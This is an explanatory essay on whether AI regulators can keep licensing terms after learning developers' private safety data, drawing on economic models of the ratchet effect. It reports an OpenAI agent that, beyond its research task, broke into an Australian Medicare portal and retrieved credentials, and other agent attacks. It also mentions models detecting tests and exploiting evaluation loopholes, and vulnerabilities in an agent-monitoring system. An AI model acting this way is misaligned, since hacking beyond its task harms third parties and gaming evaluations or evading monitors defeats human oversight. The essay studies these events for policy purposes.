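# Can a regulator keep its licensing terms after learning an AI developer's private safety data?

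## What a licence promises and what the regulator learns later

Governments usually license a dangerous product before anyone knows exactly how dangerous it is. An agency approves a drug, a reactor or an aircraft on the evidence it has, attaches conditions, and learns more once the product is in use. The company often knew some of this before the agency did. A government that licensed artificial intelligence this way would approve an AI system on stated terms and might later learn what the developer had known about its abilities and failures. Economists and lawyers have long asked whether a regulator in that position can credibly promise not to change the terms, and whether it should. Governments have issued few AI licences, so most of the evidence comes from older industries such as drugs, pesticides, nuclear power and aviation.

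In 2026 one government received an AI developer's safety information late, though outside any licensing scheme. Before dawn on 19 June, Australian time, an experimental agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a web portal with figures on Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent about government spending on medicines for skin conditions and expected it to answer from published statistics. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, and it read internal files and wrote a small file of its own. OpenAI never meant to release the model and was running it without the full safeguards of its public products. The portal held aggregate figures and no patient histories.

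Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages laid before the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a search through billions of old training and evaluation runs that the company began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a US technology firm, in July. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of it. OpenAI's account also changed. In the email, the company said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and keys. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology dated 28 September, OpenAI accepted that its models had acted without authorisation.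 IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to the newer account.

The case involved no licence. Australia had no licensing scheme for such models, and OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notifying had been at their own discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Suppose Australia had licensed OpenAI to develop models, on terms that fixed for some years how the company must contain its agents during training. A licence to sell finished products would not have covered a model that was never for sale. In September the regulator learns that the containment failed in June. It has an obvious reason to tighten the terms, since it wrote them believing that the containment would hold.

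The regulator also has a reason to hesitate before tightening the terms. OpenAI found the break-in by searching its own logs. The government's systems had missed it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to establish why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A developer that expects stricter terms after every report has less reason to search its logs carefully, which economists call the ratchet effect. The regulator could also deal with the month-long delay between the discovery and the email separately from the containment rules. It could fine the company for the delay without changing the rules, or change the rules without fining the company.

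### Licences, certificates and their terms

A licence is official permission to develop, deploy or sell a system, given on stated conditions. Where the law requires a licence, going ahead without one is an offence. Certification is a finding, by an agency or an approved private body, that a system or developer meets a standard. A certificate may have no legal force until a statute, a customer or an insurer requires it, so withdrawing one can ruin a product in one market and have little effect in another.

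Licensing terms are the conditions, duration and protections attached to either. The conditions are requirements on the developer, such as running certain tests or keeping agents off the open internet, so a licence with only conditions promises the developer very little. The duration is how long the permission lasts. The protections are the regulator's commitments to the developer, such as adding no new conditions before the licence expires or holding a hearing before revoking it.

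It also matters whether the licence covers one model or the whole company. Developers replace their models often, so a licence for one model may lose its value to the developer long before it expires. A company licence would stay useful for longer, but it would also cover models that did not exist when the regulator set the terms, so promising to keep those terms would be riskier.

### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

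Private safety data are what the developer knows, and the regulator does not, about a system's capabilities, failures and safeguards, and the cost of making it safer. At a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), some kinds of safety data are much easier for an outsider to check than others.

Some of a developer's private safety data comes from testing versions of a model before adding the refusals and filters that the public version has. These results indicate what somebody could do with the model after stealing it or getting round the filters. An outsider who tests the public version sees less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails can hide the model's full capabilities, and that rate limits on queries can leave an evaluator with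 too few runs for a statistically significant result.

The meaning of a test score also depends on how much effort went into elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can at a task through further training, better tools, more attempts or more computing time. A low score is fairly good evidence that the model lacks the ability if it came after a month of elicitation, but weak evidence if it came after an afternoon, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell how much effort was made. Developers can be wrong as well, so a regulator that obtained everything the developer knew would still not know everything about the system. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that dangerous capabilities could therefore go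 undetected before deployment.

Incident logs are unusual because a developer can hold them without knowing what is in them. OpenAI had the record of the Medicare break-in from June but didn't understand it until August. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it had gone through hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing similar. How much a company knows about its own incidents depends on how much it spends on looking for them. A duty to report what it knows is therefore weak unless a rule also requires it to look.

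Internal deployments are the least visible to outsiders. Developers use their best models inside the company to write code, generate training data and do research, sometimes before the public has heard of them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what an overseer would want to know: how long the models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. The paper found no standard procedure for reporting any of this. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both touch on internal use, but neither specifies what a developer must disclose about it. Developers stay silent partly because details of a workflow are useful to competitors. The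 paper also gives a reason closer to licensing, that admitting to high autonomy or thin human oversight could attract regulatory scrutiny.

The burden of further safeguards on the developer is probably the hardest item to verify. To set strict but workable terms, a regulator has to know how much computing power another layer of monitoring would use, how much delay it would cause, and how many customers the company would have to refuse. An outside team with enough access can rerun a capability test, but it can't easily check a company's estimate of how a safeguard would affect its release schedule, and the company gains by making that estimate high.

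### How the data come out

Disclosure by the developer is the easiest way for a regulator to learn safety data, but it is also the one that depends most on the developer's judgment. It includes public documents about a model, confidential reports to an agency, and notices after an accident. Australia got such a notice because OpenAI chose to send one. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that OpenAI had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He also said, according to KBC, that the company had since alerted the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. Company policy had always determined the speed of disclosure, which changed after the policy became embarrassing.

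Legal duties limit that discretion but do not remove it. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki, Fortune (2026) reported that no US legislation required the company to disclose such incidents. It gave the EU's reporting deadlines as 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, so the public could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

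Developers control what outside evaluators can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that evaluators get inconsistent access to models, information they often cannot verify, and days rather than weeks to work. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Most evaluators have "black-box" access, meaning they can question the model and read its answers but cannot examine its internal workings.

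*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two engagements in 2026 that went further. In March one staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That one person could find them in three weeks suggests that a good deal remains for outsiders to find. In the summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. The evaluators could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Both companies' chief executives have since committed to hosting evaluators with employee-like access.

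The remaining channel does not depend on the company's consent. An accident may affect a third party who goes public, or a whistleblower may take internal documents to an authority. In practice, one channel can lead to another. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search its logs, where it found the Medicare break-in, which it then disclosed. The difference still matters for licensing, because a regulator's promise can affect disclosure only when somebody is free to withhold the information, which is not the case when an accident exposes it.

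Whatever the channel, the regulator first sets the terms on the evidence it has, and when more data emerge it keeps the terms, loosens them, tightens them or revokes the licence. Reopening a licence means reconsidering it before it expires, with the power to tighten, suspend or revoke it. Loosening gets less attention, but a developer may well hold data showing that a costly condition achieves nothing, and a regulator that could never loosen terms could not act on that data. Setting the terms involves what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed, while those who act early may entrench measures that do not work. A regulator that licenses early should therefore expect some of its terms to look wrong later.

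### Three promises, and who makes them

A developer deciding whether to hand over its data might want any of three assurances, and people often speak of them as if they were one:

- The regulator will keep the licensing terms, whatever the data show.
- It will not punish the developer for what the developer discloses.
- It will keep the data secret.

A regulator can keep any one of these assurances and break the others. It could waive every penalty for the Medicare break-in and still impose containment rules that cost OpenAI far more than a fine. It could also leave the licence unchanged but publish the test results for competitors to read. Australia's plans after the breach include one of the assurances but not another. Companies that report in time should get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data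 hack*, a digest compiled partly by machine from press reports. But UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, says the government is also considering requiring AI companies to respond to updated standards and rules. A company could therefore report promptly and avoid a fine, then face stricter rules the following year without the government having broken its word.

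Proposals for AI oversight discuss secrecy more than any other assurance, and they usually suggest publishing a redacted summary while the regulator sees the sensitive detail. This protects a company from competitors and bad publicity, but not from the regulator's own reaction. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues concede that no summary removes the risk that regulators will find a company's internal practices concerning. Secrecy can also fail for reasons outside an agency's control. The correspondence about the Medicare portal became public because a senator asked for it and a minister tabled almost 100 pages in parliament.

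An agency can at most make promises about its own conduct. The legislature that created it can rewrite the statute, and a later government can change the policy, the budget or the people in charge. A government can also reverse its own policy. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that in its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government abandoned the mandatory guardrails it had earlier proposed and set up an AI Safety Institute without statutory powers. In July 2026, two months before it heard about the portal, the same government said it would legislate national AI standards. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that in November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the breach and announced a safety regulator with power to enforce significant penalties. The bill is due in 2027.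 If an Australian agency had promised a developer in December 2025 that the developer's obligations wouldn't change for five years, the agency might have been sincere but unable to keep the promise.

Economists use "commitment" to mean the ability to bind one's later choices, so that a promise holds even when breaking it has become attractive. Can a regulator commit when it answers to a legislature and keeps receiving new data? And should it want to, when the data it has promised not to act on may show that the system is dangerous?

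## Why a developer hides what it knows when terms can be tightened

A regulator can make a promise sincerely and still want to break it later. Suppose it promises developers that it won't change their licensing terms if they share their safety data. The promise helps the regulator at first, because developers have less to fear from sharing. Once the regulator has the data, the promise only stops it from using what it has learnt. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. A developer that expects the regulator to change its mind keeps the data to itself, so the regulator gets neither the data nor a safer system.

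### The ratchet effect

The first economic models of the problem came out of the study of Soviet-style planning. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) models a planner who pays a factory according to its output, then revises the pay scheme after seeing what it produces. A factory that does well this year faces a harder scheme next year, so its managers hold output back, which is the original form of the ratchet effect.

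The factory has either high or low productivity, and only its managers know which. It deals with the planner for two periods. A productive factory can pass for an unproductive one by producing less in period 1. It loses some pay then but protects a profit in period 2, because a planner who knew its productivity would leave it none. If pretending costs less than the profit it protects, both kinds of factory produce the same amount and the planner learns nothing, which economists call pooling. If pretending costs more than any profit it could protect, the factories separate, meaning their output shows which kind they are. Between these two cases, a productive factory hides its productivity some of the time. The planner can often make separation more likely by offering a larger bonus per unit in period 1, which makes underproduction more expensive, but it then pays extra for the information.

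Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, applied the idea to a regulator and a firm. The regulator sees the firm's costs but can't tell how efficient the firm is or how hard its managers are working. A regulator that could commit to future terms would offer the same contract in both periods, ignoring what it learnt in between. Laffont and Tirole assume that the regulator can't commit, mainly because "the current administration cannot bind future ones". As examples, they mention electric utilities, which often stop benefiting from their own cost savings once the regulator adjusts its terms, and garment workers at Levi's who hid stock to avoid looking too productive. They heard the second example by word of mouth. The examples show that the behaviour is plausible but don't measure how common it is.

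Their main result is more pessimistic than the factory model. When efficiency can take any value in a range, no period-1 contract gets every firm to reveal its efficiency. The proof relies on two temptations. Let *g* be the change in a firm's period-1 payoff, per unit of efficiency, from posing as slightly less efficient than it is, and let *δ* be the weight on period 2.

- A firm that understates its efficiency gains *g* now and *δ* later, since the regulator sets its next contract too generously. Deterring this requires *g* + *δ* ≤ 0.
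- A firm that overstates its efficiency gains −*g* now and loses nothing later, since it can quit before the demanding contract arrives. Deterring this requires *g* ≥ 0.

The two conditions cannot both hold when *δ* is positive. Any bonus large enough to get efficient firms to reveal that they are efficient also attracts less efficient firms, which collect it and leave.

Hold-up resembles the ratchet effect, but it can happen even when the firm has no private information. In *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process*, Blackmon and Zeckhauser explain that once a utility has made an irreversible investment, its regulator can deny it a return on the money. An AI developer would face the same problem if a regulator waited until the developer had paid for an expensive training run and then added conditions. Better disclosure would not prevent this, because the regulator could do it even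 if it had known everything about the system from the start.

Renegotiation by consent differs in that both sides want the change. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* has an example in which a firm's choice of employment in one period reveals its circumstances to its insurer. The contract then requires inefficiently low employment in the next period, and both parties would gain by dropping that requirement. But the requirement was there to keep firms honest, and it no longer does so if they expect it to be dropped. In licensing, a developer might accept a cap on users to prove that its safeguards are expensive. Once it had proved this, both the developer and the regulator would like to lift the cap, and other developers would learn that they lose little by accepting one.

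A captured regulator serves the firm's interests. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) treats capture as an informal exchange of favours, in which a firm that openly hires a friendly official shows later officials that being accommodating is rewarded. A captured regulator may keep every promise it makes to a developer, so an outsider who sees licensing terms left unchanged after bad news can't tell from that alone whether the regulator is honouring a commitment or returning a favour.

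### A licence over two periods

A small example shows how the ratchet effect would work in licensing. A developer earns 6 in each period from its licence, before paying to meet the terms. The regulator can set lenient or strict terms. It wants strict terms for a developer that can afford them, but would rather license a high-cost developer on lenient terms than lose it. It doesn't know whether the developer's costs are high or low.

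| Developer | Cost under lenient terms | Profit under lenient terms | Cost under strict terms | Profit under strict terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| High-cost | 4 | 2 | 9 | −3 |

Period 2 has a weight of *w*. If period 1 is the first year of a licence and period 2 is the next three, *w* is about 3.

A low-cost developer that hides its costs gets lenient terms throughout and makes 5 + 5*w*. If it reveals them by accepting strict terms, it makes 2 + 2*w*, so the regulator has to offer it at least the difference, 3 + 3*w*, to come forward. The regulator has to pay all of this in period 1. By period 2 it knows that the developer can bear strict terms and will stay for a profit of 2, so it has no reason to pay more.

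The large early payment gives the high-cost developer a reason to imitate a low-cost one. It can accept strict terms in period 1, lose 3 by complying, collect the payment of 3 + 3*w*, and give up the licence before period 2, which leaves it with 3*w*. If it were honest about its costs, it would get 2 + 2*w*, so imitation is more profitable when *w* exceeds 2.

| Weight of period 2 | Reward the low-cost developer needs | High-cost developer's profit from imitating and leaving | High-cost developer's profit from honesty |
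|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 8 |

A regulator that could commit to its terms would pay 3 in each period. The low-cost developer would then make 5 per period under strict terms, as much as it could make by hiding its low cost, so a slightly larger payment would make it prefer strict terms. The high-cost developer would make nothing under strict terms, even with the payment, and would prefer its lenient profit of 2. The two developers would therefore choose different terms at any value of *w*. The total reward is worth 3 + 3*w*, as before. Commitment only lets the regulator spread the reward over both periods, so that a developer planning to leave early misses most of it.

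The high-cost developer's scheme also depends on being able to leave. If it had to stay for period 2 under strict terms, it would lose another 3*w* and end with nothing. Laffont and Tirole report a related result by David Baron and David Besanko, who found that firms can reveal their costs when the regulator must treat them fairly and they must stay. A regulator would find it hard to hold an AI developer to its licence in this way, because the company could collect its reward and retire the model a few months later for what looked like ordinary commercial reasons.

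A model with only two types of developer also makes the problem look easier than it is. Laffont and Tirole found that when firms come in a finite number of types, the regulator may be able to get them to reveal their type. But the contracts this requires become more extreme as the types become more numerous and closer together, until the regulator would not want to offer them. They also found that when uncertainty about the firm is small, the regulator does best with a great deal of pooling, and they argue that in practice it would probably set a single cost target for all firms. The equivalent in licensing is one set of terms for all developers, including those that could easily do better.

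A regulator might avoid rewards by setting strict terms for everyone from the start and letting high-cost developers leave. Freixas and colleagues show that a planner may choose to drive out the less efficient factory to gain information, even when it would keep both in a one-period setting. If most developers are low-cost, exclusion can be the best policy anyway, and the regulator has no promise to break. But a developer may have high costs because it is small, or because it publishes its models' weights and so cannot monitor how people use them. Strict terms would exclude these developers' systems whether or not they were dangerous.

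Few regulators would pay developers in cash. They would more likely offer speed, such as a decision six months sooner, or scope, such as permission to sell to more customers or let a system act with less supervision. Even a regulator that developers don't trust can offer speed, because it can't take back the six months. But the time saved can't exceed the length of the review, while the reward in the example grows with the length of the licence. Scope benefits the developer for as long as the licence lasts, so it depends on a promise that the regulator could break by narrowing the scope in period 2. Wider scope also exposes more people to the system, so a regulator that rewards developers for safety data with scope gives up some safety.

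### Asking for the truth

Economists who design contracts and auctions usually simplify their work with the revelation principle. Under this principle, a designer can achieve the outcome of any procedure by asking participants for their private information and setting rewards so that they do best by answering truthfully. The designer then only needs to compare procedures in which everyone tells the truth. Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, explain why this simplification fails for a designer who can commit to only one period at a time. A truthful answer reveals what kind of participant gave it, and the designer will use that knowledge in the next period, so the participant may prefer to lie now.

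Part of the principle still holds. According to Doval and Skreta, Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed in 2001 that a designer who sees the reports can still ask participants for their type, if the aim is an outcome that could not be improved for one side without hurting the other. But the designer can no longer assume that the answers are true. Even in the best available procedure, some participants may lie some of the time, as the productive factory does between pooling and separation. A questionnaire with some false answers may therefore be the best a regulator can get, and rewriting the questions would not help.

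In Doval and Skreta's solution, the participant reports truthfully and in private to a procedure, and the designer sees only the message that the procedure then publishes. They prove that this message can be the belief the designer should now hold, for instance that a firm is 70 per cent likely to be low-cost. The designer thus chooses in advance how much to learn, but its next action must be the one it would want to take given that belief.

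A testing body could read a developer's raw results and give the regulator only a broad grade. If one grade covered both low-cost and high-cost developers, the regulator couldn't tell which of them could afford stricter terms, so a low-cost developer would have less to fear from accurate tests. But the regulator would also know less about each system. And the arrangement works only while the regulator can't see the raw results, which would be hard to guarantee for an agency with the power to demand documents.

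The ratchet effect may persist even though AI safety data go out of date quickly. If a new model has different safety costs, a developer gives away less by being open about the old one, but it may still have reason to hide what it knows. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (Banchio and Yang, 2021) studies a similar case, in which a seller deals twice with a buyer whose private valuation changes between sales but remains related to its earlier level. Although the seller can learn from the first sale, it earns no more than it would by announcing both prices in advance, however weak the relation. It would like to reward an early purchase with a lower price later, but after seeing the purchase it is tempted to raise the price, and the buyer knows this.

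By analogy, a regulator without commitment might do as well by announcing its terms for several years as by adjusting them to what it learns. The analogy is limited because Banchio and Yang's seller cares about revenue and never discovers that its product is hurting somebody. Banchio and Yang also restrict the seller to setting prices, and they acknowledge that sticking to announced prices takes some commitment too.

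### Cheap safety and hidden danger

The firms in these models hide that they could do more at little cost, because the regulator would be tempted to demand it. An AI developer may have a similar secret, for example that another layer of monitoring would add almost nothing to its computing bill. It may also know that its system is dangerous in a way the regulator has not realised.

A regulator that promises not to tighten a developer's terms after learning its safety costs gives up some safety gains. In the example, a regulator that left the low-cost developer on lenient terms would miss an improvement costing the developer only 3 per period. The public would still get the level of safety that the regulator judged acceptable when it granted the licence. A regulator can reasonably decide to accept this loss in order to learn what safety costs, since the knowledge would help it write better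 terms for the next applicant.

A regulator that promises not to act on a developer's data about a danger leaves a known danger in place. Suppose the regulator granted lenient terms expecting the public to lose 1 per period, and the developer's data show that the loss is 20. Strict terms would cost the low-cost developer 3 more per period, while keeping the promise would cost the public up to 19. The people who bear that loss had no part in the bargain. The data would still have some value if nobody could act on them, because the developer might fix the fault voluntarily and the regulator could warn other companies, but most of their value lies in being able to stop the harm.

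A developer with private information about its costs would reveal it to a regulator that it trusted to keep paying for strict terms each year. A developer that knows before licensing that its system is dangerous expects disclosure to bring strict terms or no licence, so a promise to keep the terms unchanged afterwards gives it little reason to disclose the danger. Such a promise matters more when the developer discovers the danger after getting its licence, because it could then lose lenient terms by reporting, even if the law spares it a penalty.

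A regulator could promise to ignore what it learns about a developer's costs while reserving the right to act on danger, but the same data often reveals both. The vulnerabilities that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring system showed that it was weaker than anyone had thought. If fixing them took an afternoon, that also showed that better monitoring required little work. A regulator that wanted to tighten its terms because the improvement was easy could say it was responding to the danger, and it would often be partly right. How much a developer can rely on the promise therefore depends on who decides which of the two reasons justified the change.

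### What hiding would look like in AI testing

A capability test has much the same structure as Laffont and Tirole's model of a regulated firm. In their model, the firm's cost is its inherent inefficiency minus its managers' effort, and the regulator sees only the resulting cost. A test score likewise combines what an AI model can do with the effort spent on eliciting it. A developer could make its AI model look weaker than it is, without reporting anything false, by leaving out tools a determined user would have, allowing fewer attempts, or stopping while the score was still safely below a threshold.

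A developer could also decline to run a test. The firms in the economic models know their own type from the start, but an AI developer often has to spend money to discover what its model can do, and it can choose not to. Staff who never tested a model for an ability have no result to hide or lie about. A developer can also overestimate the delay a safeguard would cause by never trying to build the safeguard faster. Penalties for false statements would miss most of this behaviour, since it involves few false statements.

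The incidents of 2026 provide no convincing evidence that AI developers do any of this to keep lenient terms. Such evidence might be internal messages showing that staff cut a test short for that reason, or a fall in elicitation effort after a new rule tied obligations to scores. OpenAI was slow to notice the Medicare break-in, but it had no Australian licence to protect and, until the attack on Hugging Face, little reason to pay for a search. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues give both trade secrecy and fear of regulatory scrutiny as reasons for companies' silence about internal deployments, and an outsider can't tell which reason applies.

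The case for expecting a ratchet effect in AI therefore rests on incentives and on evidence from older industries. Freixas and colleagues cite work from 1982 on how regulators revised car emission controls and how manufacturers responded strategically. Carmakers are a closer parallel to AI developers than Soviet factories are, because a carmaker that shows it can build a cleaner engine gives the regulator grounds for a tighter limit. A developer may fear tightening even before any licensing scheme exists. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from a non-profit that favours building the means to halt AI development, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect governments to become more involved as AI grows in military and economic importance. A company that shares this expectation will put less trust in the present government's promises about terms.

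### Reputation, with only a few developers

A regulator that deals with many developers over many years may keep its word so that others will keep disclosing. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025), in *Turning the Ratchet*, work out when this motive is strong enough. In their model, an employer faces a very large number of workers, some of whom privately know that they can do the job cheaply. The employer can sign binding contracts for only one period at a time, so it can break any promise about later periods. But every worker sees it do so, and those who have not yet revealed that they can work cheaply then never will. Before breaking a promise to one worker, the employer therefore has to weigh the saving against everything it could still have learnt from the rest.

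The threat works only while the employer still has something to learn. In the best arrangement, some low-cost workers therefore reveal their costs in every period until all of them have done so. Each gets good terms for a limited time, after which the employer takes the entire surplus. The employer would like to pay the rewards as early as possible, since it can't be tempted to withdraw what it has already paid. It can't pay everything at once, because high-cost workers would take the money and leave, as in the licensing example. If a regulator behaved in the same way, a developer that disclosed private information about its costs would get favourable terms for some years and strict terms after that. On these assumptions, reputation can support only a time-limited promise.

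The arrangement can fail even in a large population. Ekmekci and colleagues compare what the employer gains in each period from knowing that a worker is low-cost with what it loses by finding out. The loss is what the employer gives up per period on a worker it is still rewarding, multiplied by the discounted length of the reward phase. When everyone is patient, workers reveal their costs if the gain exceeds the loss under some feasible contract, and hide them if the gain falls short under every feasible contract. In a numerical example where the high-cost worker's unit cost is 3, revelation works if the low-cost worker's is 1.5 or 2 and fails if it is 2.5. The closer the two costs are, the less the employer gains from knowing which worker it has. Frontier developers with similar methods and safety costs may be in that position, and a regulator would gain little by finding out which of them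 had slightly lower costs.

The number of developers is a bigger obstacle. Suppose there are five, and one discloses each year. After the fifth disclosure the regulator has nobody left to learn from, so it tightens the terms for all five. The fifth developer foresees this and stays silent. The fourth would then be the last to disclose, so it stays silent too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier developer. Ekmekci and colleagues confirm that with a fixed and finite group of sufficiently patient workers, nobody reveals anything. The frontier AI industry has only a handful of companies, so this result appears to apply to it.

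The arrangement could still work if new private information keeps appearing. When new workers replace those who leave, revelation becomes possible again even in a small group, and fast enough turnover can make it work where a large fixed population would fail. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that new technology could have a similar effect. AI developers keep producing models with new capabilities and faults, so a single large developer could punish a regulator that broke its word over one model by withholding what it knows about later ones, without help from other developers. But unlike a worker who leaves, the company stays, so a regulator that learns it can add monitoring cheaply to one model will suspect the same of the next. The company then has less information to withhold, so the regulator has less to lose by breaking its word.

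Utility regulation offers some historical evidence that a regulator can build a reputation through its dealings with only a few firms. Blackmon and Zeckhauser argue that utility regulators have kept their commitments mostly because they continue to need investment. A regulator that refused to let one power company recover its costs would have trouble getting the next plant built. An AI regulator also needs repeated cooperation, but the punishment for breaking its commitments would be less visible, since the public notices a power shortage more readily than a test that nobody ran. The regulator could lose developers' trust and still receive reports that looked the same as before.

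Developers would also have to recognise when the regulator had broken its promise. If it tightens a rival's terms on the basis of confidential data, other companies can't tell whether it exploited private cost information or responded to a real danger. They might stop disclosing after a justified intervention, or overlook an opportunistic one. Officials' time in office also matters. Laffont and Tirole note that a government expecting to be replaced gives the future less weight than the firm does, which makes the firm even less likely to reveal what it knows. An agency head with two years left would lose little if developers stopped disclosing in year five.

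When developers compete, a regulator can learn something about each from the others, even without its cooperation. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* studies firms whose private information is correlated, so the regulator can judge each by the others' performance. With such firms, the regulator's inability to rule out renegotiating a long-term contract makes no difference. Short-term contracts do worse when there are limits on what the regulator can make a firm pay. If one AI company showed that it could monitor its agents cheaply, a regulator would doubt a competitor that claimed it could not, so the competitor would gain less by hiding what it knows. The comparison is weaker where companies differ in computing power, customers or willingness to publish their weights. Comparison also gives developers a shared interest in staying quiet, since one company's openness would bring stricter terms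 for all of them.

Competition between governments can make their promises more believable. In *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*, Roland and Sekkat trace the ratchet effect in state-owned industry to managers having nowhere else to work. A sizeable private sector gives them an alternative, so the government has to honour its incentive schemes to keep them. A developer that can move its training and sales to another country can put similar pressure on a regulator to keep its terms. But it can threaten to leave over any stricter terms, including those that respond to a real danger.

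## When a promise not to reopen is worth making

A developer that fears stricter terms may hide its data or never release the system. A regulator might therefore promise not to reopen a licence so that developers propose worthwhile projects, even if it expected no extra disclosure. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, work out when such a promise makes society better off. Their main application is company mergers, which regulators approve based on forecasts and sometimes regret approving. The US Federal Trade Commission approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, and in 2020 it sued Facebook over its strategy of buying competitors.

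### The model

A firm proposes an activity, such as releasing an AI system, and the regulator blocks or allows it. If the activity goes ahead, its social value in period 1 is *h*, which counts all gains and losses, including the firm's profit, and can be negative. Nobody knows *h* in advance. Everybody learns it during period 1, but only if the activity takes place.

The regulator then decides whether the activity may continue into period 2, whose weight is here called *n*. If the regulator stops the activity, the firm pays a reversal cost of *k*. The regulator cares about total welfare, so it counts *k* as a loss too.

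Letting a harmful activity continue costs society −*nh*. The regulator reverses its approval when this cost exceeds *k*, that is, when *h* is below −*k*/*n*. It leaves a slightly harmful activity in place because reversing the approval would cost more than tolerating the harm, although it would have blocked the activity had it known about the harm beforehand.

If the firm goes ahead and the regulator reviews the result, the expected values are:

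- Welfare = E[*h*] + *n* × Pr(stands) × E[*h* if it stands] − *k* × Pr(reversed)
- Profit = E[*π*] + *n* × Pr(stands) × E[*π* if it stands] − *k* × Pr(reversed)

E is an expected value, Pr is a probability, and *π* is the firm's profit per period. The first term in each line covers period 1, when the activity runs regardless of its effects. The second covers period 2 in the cases where the regulator leaves the activity alone, and the third is the cost of undoing it in the other cases.

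The two lines have the same reversal cost but different gains. If a project benefits the public a great deal and the firm only a little, expected welfare can be positive while expected profit is negative. The result is a chilling effect, where the firm never proposes a worthwhile project because the regulator might later withdraw approval.

A promise never to reopen removes this risk for the firm. But if the firm would have gone ahead anyway, the promise can only reduce welfare, because a regulator with the power to reverse can always choose not to use it.

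### A worked example

Suppose a system has an 80 per cent chance of being beneficial, with a social value of 4 per period and a profit of 0.1 for the developer. It has a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, with a social value of −10 and a profit of 1. Period 2 has a weight of 2 and reversal costs 6.

The regulator would reverse a harmful system, since two more periods of harm would lower welfare by 20. The developer's expected profit in period 1 is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. In period 2 it expects 2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16, and its expected reversal cost is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Its total expected profit is −0.76, so it stays out and welfare is 0.

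If the regulator promises never to reopen the licence, the developer expects a payoff of 3 × 0.28 = 0.84 and goes ahead. The average social value per period is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so welfare over both periods is 3.6. The promise is better than nothing, but it leaves the public with a harmful system one time in five.

Compensation does better. The regulator can still reverse, but must pay the developer 3.8 if it does. Reversal happens one time in five, so the expected payment is 0.76, just enough for the developer to break even. The payment only moves money from the public to the developer, so it doesn't affect total welfare, which is 1.2 + 2 × 0.8 × 4 − 1.2 = 6.4.

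The ranking changes if the system is more harmful. If the harmful outcome is −20 instead of −10, the average social value per period falls to −0.8, so the promise makes society worse off than if the system had never existed.

| Policy | Developer's expected profit | Welfare if the harmful outcome is −10 | Welfare if the harmful outcome is −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review without compensation | −0.76, so it stays out | 0 | 0 |
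| Promise never to reopen | 0.84 | 3.6 | −2.4 |
| Review with 3.8 paid on reversal | 0 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the promise helps only if the harm is between 3 and 16 per period. Below 3, the regulator would leave the system in place anyway, so the developer doesn't need a promise. Above 16, the public would be better off without the system. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find a similar middle range in an example about environmental permits.

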